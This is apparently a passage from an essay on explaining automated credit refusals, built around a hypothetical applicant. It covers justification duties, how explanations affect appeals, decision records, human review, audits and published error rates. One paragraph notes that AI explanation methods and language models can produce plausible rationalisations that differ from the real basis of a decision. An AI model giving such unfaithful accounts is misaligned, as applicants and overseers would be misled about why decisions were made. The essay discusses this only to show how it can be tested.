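The paragraph gives Ana several claims to dispute, none of which appeared in the original letter. She could reply that her balance comes from one dental bill, so the pattern doesn't fit her. A consumer group could ask how old the records are, since the lender now refuses people with such scores and can't be collecting new evidence about them. Anyone could ask why the limit is 5 in 100, since the law doesn't set that figure and, by the lender's own numbers, 88 in 100 people with scores like Ana's would have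 repaid.

Górski's alternative therefore adds something valuable, but his criticism applies mainly to raw technical output, such as "card use: −15". Ana's letter had already put that output into words and explained what would have changed the result. He also wants a justification to be convincing, which is risky because a lender could write a persuasive defence of refusing people on low incomes when card use had decided the case. Although nobody can check what really led a judge to a decision, the lender can find out which factors determined a scorecard's result, so it has no excuse for giving a different reason.

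One of his own examples shows why people need both. He imagines an applicant being told that their age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a rejection. The applicant could use that figure as evidence of age discrimination, but a lender writing its own justification would be unlikely to volunteer it.

Górski's legal claim is also open to doubt. He reads a duty to justify into the Consumer Credit Directive because it requires an explanation of the "significance" and "effects" of automated processing as well as its logic. But those words may refer only to how the score affected the application. Górski acknowledges that critics have called similar readings "creative", though he reports that Berlin's data protection authority already requires a justification.

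*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) identifies four functions of explanations and warns that fulfilling one doesn't automatically fulfil the others. These functions are a convenient checklist for Ana's original letter.

| Function | What the person learns | Ana's original letter |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Which inputs and procedures influenced the outcome | Yes |
| Normative | Why the standards are just | No |
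| Actionable | How to correct the outcome or have it reviewed | Yes |
| Institutional | Who approved the decision and who supervises it | Only that a member of staff can change it |

The new paragraph partly fills the second row. For the last row, the lender could name its regulator and the manager responsible for the scorecard.

A language model could draft such paragraphs, and Górski suggests combining it with logical rules written by experts to limit false statements. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, warn that methods for interpreting AI can produce plausible rationalisations of its decisions. They recommend mixing some deliberately wrong examples into the output and having experts review it all without knowing where it came from. If reviewers at Ana's lender approve the wrong paragraphs as readily as the right ones, the lender can't treat a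 convincing paragraph as evidence that the decision was sound.

### When explanations put people off appealing

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received a process explanation of how the AI worked, another received an outcome explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, reports the results on seven-point scales.

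| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process) or 4.33 (outcome) |

The researchers attribute most of the rise in trust to respect. People who got an explanation felt that the court had taken them seriously, and this accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Respect is worth having even if it changes nothing else. If the ruling was right, a person is better off not appealing, because an appeal can cause months of worry and cost a lot of money.

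But the process explanation discouraged people from appealing almost as much as the outcome explanation did, even though a general account of how an AI works gives a person little basis for judging their own ruling. It is also easier to say you would appeal than to do it, so the effect on real appeals could be larger or smaller.

Whether fewer appeals are a benefit depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and its reviewers correct every mistake that someone appeals.

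| | Mistaken refusals appealed | Correct refusals appealed | All appeals | Appeals that succeed | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 30 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 300 | 10% | 70 |
| Explanation that informs | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 260 | 31% | 20 |

Appeals fall sharply with either explanation, so a lender that counted only appeals would think both had worked. But the reassuring explanation leaves 20 more people wrongly refused than no explanation at all. The share of appeals that succeed is a better measure, because it rises only when more of the appeals come from people with good grounds.

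The share of appealed decisions that are overturned can also mislead if hardly anyone appeals. Sanchez and Yu mention the congressional investigations into nH Predict, software that the American insurer UnitedHealth used in connection with patients' care. A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleged that over 90 per cent of appealed refusals were overturned, but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the software decides what it covers. If the lawsuit's figures are right, even a good appeals process helped almost no policyholders, because so few used it.

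Ana's lender can look for this problem when it tests whether readers spot the error in her card statement. It should ask every reader whether they would request a review. If the new letter makes people less likely to request one even when the statement shows a mistake, the letter is too reassuring.

### When the lender doesn't have the evidence

So far Ana's lender has had everything it needs to explain the refusal, because it wrote the scorecard. Many organisations buy their tools and can't reconstruct a decision afterwards. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot and Jankov describe decisions as the product of a chain of models, data sources, software services, business rules and people, often controlled by different companies. A typical system records an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often doesn't record which version of the model ran, what instructions and documents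 the model received, or what thresholds the company applied to the result. If the supplier has since replaced the model, running the application again won't show what happened.

Górski adds that the makers and users of a tool may each know little about the other's part, because of technical problems, poor communication or trade secrecy. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) objects that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

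An organisation can do much of this for itself by keeping a record of each decision. For Ana, the record would contain:

- her four inputs and where each came from
- the version of the scorecard and the cut-off on that day
- the score and the letter she received
- anything a member of staff changed, and why.

For a language model bought from a supplier, the record must also include the exact instructions given to the model, any documents it retrieved, its settings and its full output. The contract should require the supplier to keep old versions of the model available for as long as applicants can complain. Because the records contain personal data, the lender must protect them and eventually delete them.

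If the records are missing, the lender should tell the applicant that it can't reconstruct the decision, rather than make up a likely reason. It should also have someone make a new decision.

### Whether better methods will solve the problem

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines what European law requires of AI explanations in several fields, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company managers. Each field needed explanations with different properties, and existing methods didn't fully provide them. The main gaps were in the correctness of the explanations and in estimates of how far to trust them.

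*The explanation dialogues (2025)* describes a study in which researchers showed explanation methods to legal scholars, whose views ranged from sceptical to optimistic. The scholars found shortcomings in how understandable the explanations were, what information they gave and how well they would help someone exercise her rights. The study also raises the possibility that a company and the person it decides about want different things from an explanation.

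Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber have since systematically reviewed the research that tries to connect the two fields. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), they found that most of it fails to do so. The post gives little basis for judging the review, but the review's conclusion fits the earlier findings.

Different readers need different explanation methods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assigns LIME to developers and people who adjudicate disputes, SHAP to auditors and adjudicators, and counterfactuals to the person affected. It notes that a counterfactual may not reflect how the model works internally. It also warns that generating an explanation does not prove fairness.

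Better explanation methods would make the letters more accurate, but Ana still couldn't use them to judge whether 5 defaults in 100 is a reasonable limit, and the lender still wouldn't have records that nobody kept.

### Three complaints that Ana might have

What the lender should offer besides an explanation depends on what the applicant objects to. Ana might have any of these complaints:

- "That late payment isn't mine."
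- "The card figure is right, but it's a dental bill and I'm paying it off."
- "Your scorecard is unfair to people who have to move often."

For her complaint about the late payment, Ana needs a way to contest the facts, which her letter already gives her. The lender must then rescore her application within a set time and pass the correction on to the credit bureau. This is probably the cheapest help the lender can give and the easiest for a layperson to use, but it works only for facts Ana can recognise as wrong. She could spot somebody else's phone bill, but not an error in a rating a model had inferred about her.

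Correcting facts doesn't help with the dental bill, because every fact in the file is true. She needs the human review her letter offers, though reviewers can fail in the same ways as operators. According to Górski, officials in the Dutch benefits scandal relied on the results because "computer said so".

The lender can reduce this risk by having the reviewer read Ana's letter and bank statements and write down a provisional decision before seeing the score. The reviewer should be someone other than the person who refused her, and should tell her in writing what he concluded about the dental bill. The lender can test its reviewers with practice files, as it does its loan officers. If the reviewers confirm nearly all the faulty refusals in those files, applicants aren't getting a real review.

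Neither remedy deals with the complaint about people who move often. The reviewer could make an exception for Ana, but the scorecard would still give everyone else two points for each year at an address. Sanchez and Yu, building on work by Bamberger, Mulligan and Wang, argue that people should be able to challenge a system's design and configuration as well as its output. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in the courts, similarly argues that courts should take technical and organisational measures while still developing a system. Otherwise, trade secrets or security concerns could later block the explanations people need to contest a ruling.

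A single applicant can't easily make this kind of challenge, because she has only her own letter and no way to compare it with anyone else's. An outside auditor can compare thousands of decisions and could check, for example, whether people who move often but repay on time get lower scores than other reliable borrowers. The auditor could also check whether the letters are less accurate for some groups than for others, which no applicant would notice from her own letter. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that LIME and SHAP explanations can be biased between groups of people.

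An auditor can also see material that the lender has good reason to keep from the public. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* suggests different levels of access to protect personal data, security and trade secrets. Ana then has to trust the auditor instead of the lender. She has better reason to do so if the lender can't choose which files the auditor sees, the auditor publishes his findings, and somebody can force the lender to act on them.

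### Error rates that applicants can use

Published figures are free for Ana to read, and she needs no technical training to understand them if the lender chooses them well. For example, the lender could write, "Last year 1,200 people asked us to review a refusal because of card use, and we changed the decision for 180 of them." Ana can then see that about 15 per cent of such requests succeed, though her own chances may be better or worse because people with strong grounds are more likely to ask. A statement such as "Our model is 89 per cent accurate" is no use to her.

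To estimate how many refusals were mistakes, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see who repays. Suppose it lends to 200 people who scored between 40 and 49, and 16 of them do not repay. That is 8 in 100, which is above the lender's limit of 5, so by its own standard the lender was right to refuse people in that group. But 92 in 100 would have repaid, and each of them could fairly call her refusal a mistake. The lender should therefore publish the share who repaid and say what it counts as an error, because a single "error rate" would hide that choice.

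Borrowers in the sample who can't repay end up in debt and with a damaged credit record. The lender should keep the loans small and check as usual that each person can afford the repayments. It shouldn't extend the experiment to people with scores as low as Ana's.

| What the lender offers | What it gives a layperson | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Route to contest | A way to correct a wrong fact and get a new decision | Help her find errors she can't recognise |
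| Human review | Someone who can hear what the score leaves out and change the result | Change the rule for other people, or work if the reviewer just follows the tool |
| Outside audit | A check on patterns that no single applicant can see | Tell her whether her own refusal was right |
| Published error rates | A rough idea of how often the lender is wrong and whether a review is worth requesting | Show whether she is one of the mistakes |

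### Who makes the lender do it

A lender has little reason to pay for an audit that might embarrass it, and Ana can't order one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found the same weakness across the UK after taking over 70 written submissions and holding ten sessions of oral evidence. People often don't know that AI is affecting them. Many existing laws may apply, but the committee called the picture "patchy and confused". Several regulators deal with parts of the problem and no single body coordinates them, so some people harmed by AI will have no redress.

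Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Prisoners and workers depend on the organisation that made the decision, so complaining is riskier for them than for a loan applicant.

The committee recommended that the government introduce an AI bill, a new regulator, strong sanctions and a ban on the most dangerous uses, but these recommendations are not law. A regulator could help with complaints that Ana can't pursue alone, because it could demand a developer's records and order a lender to change a rule. It would still rely on people like her to report suspected problems, which they can do only if the letter tells them that software scored them and what it counted against them.
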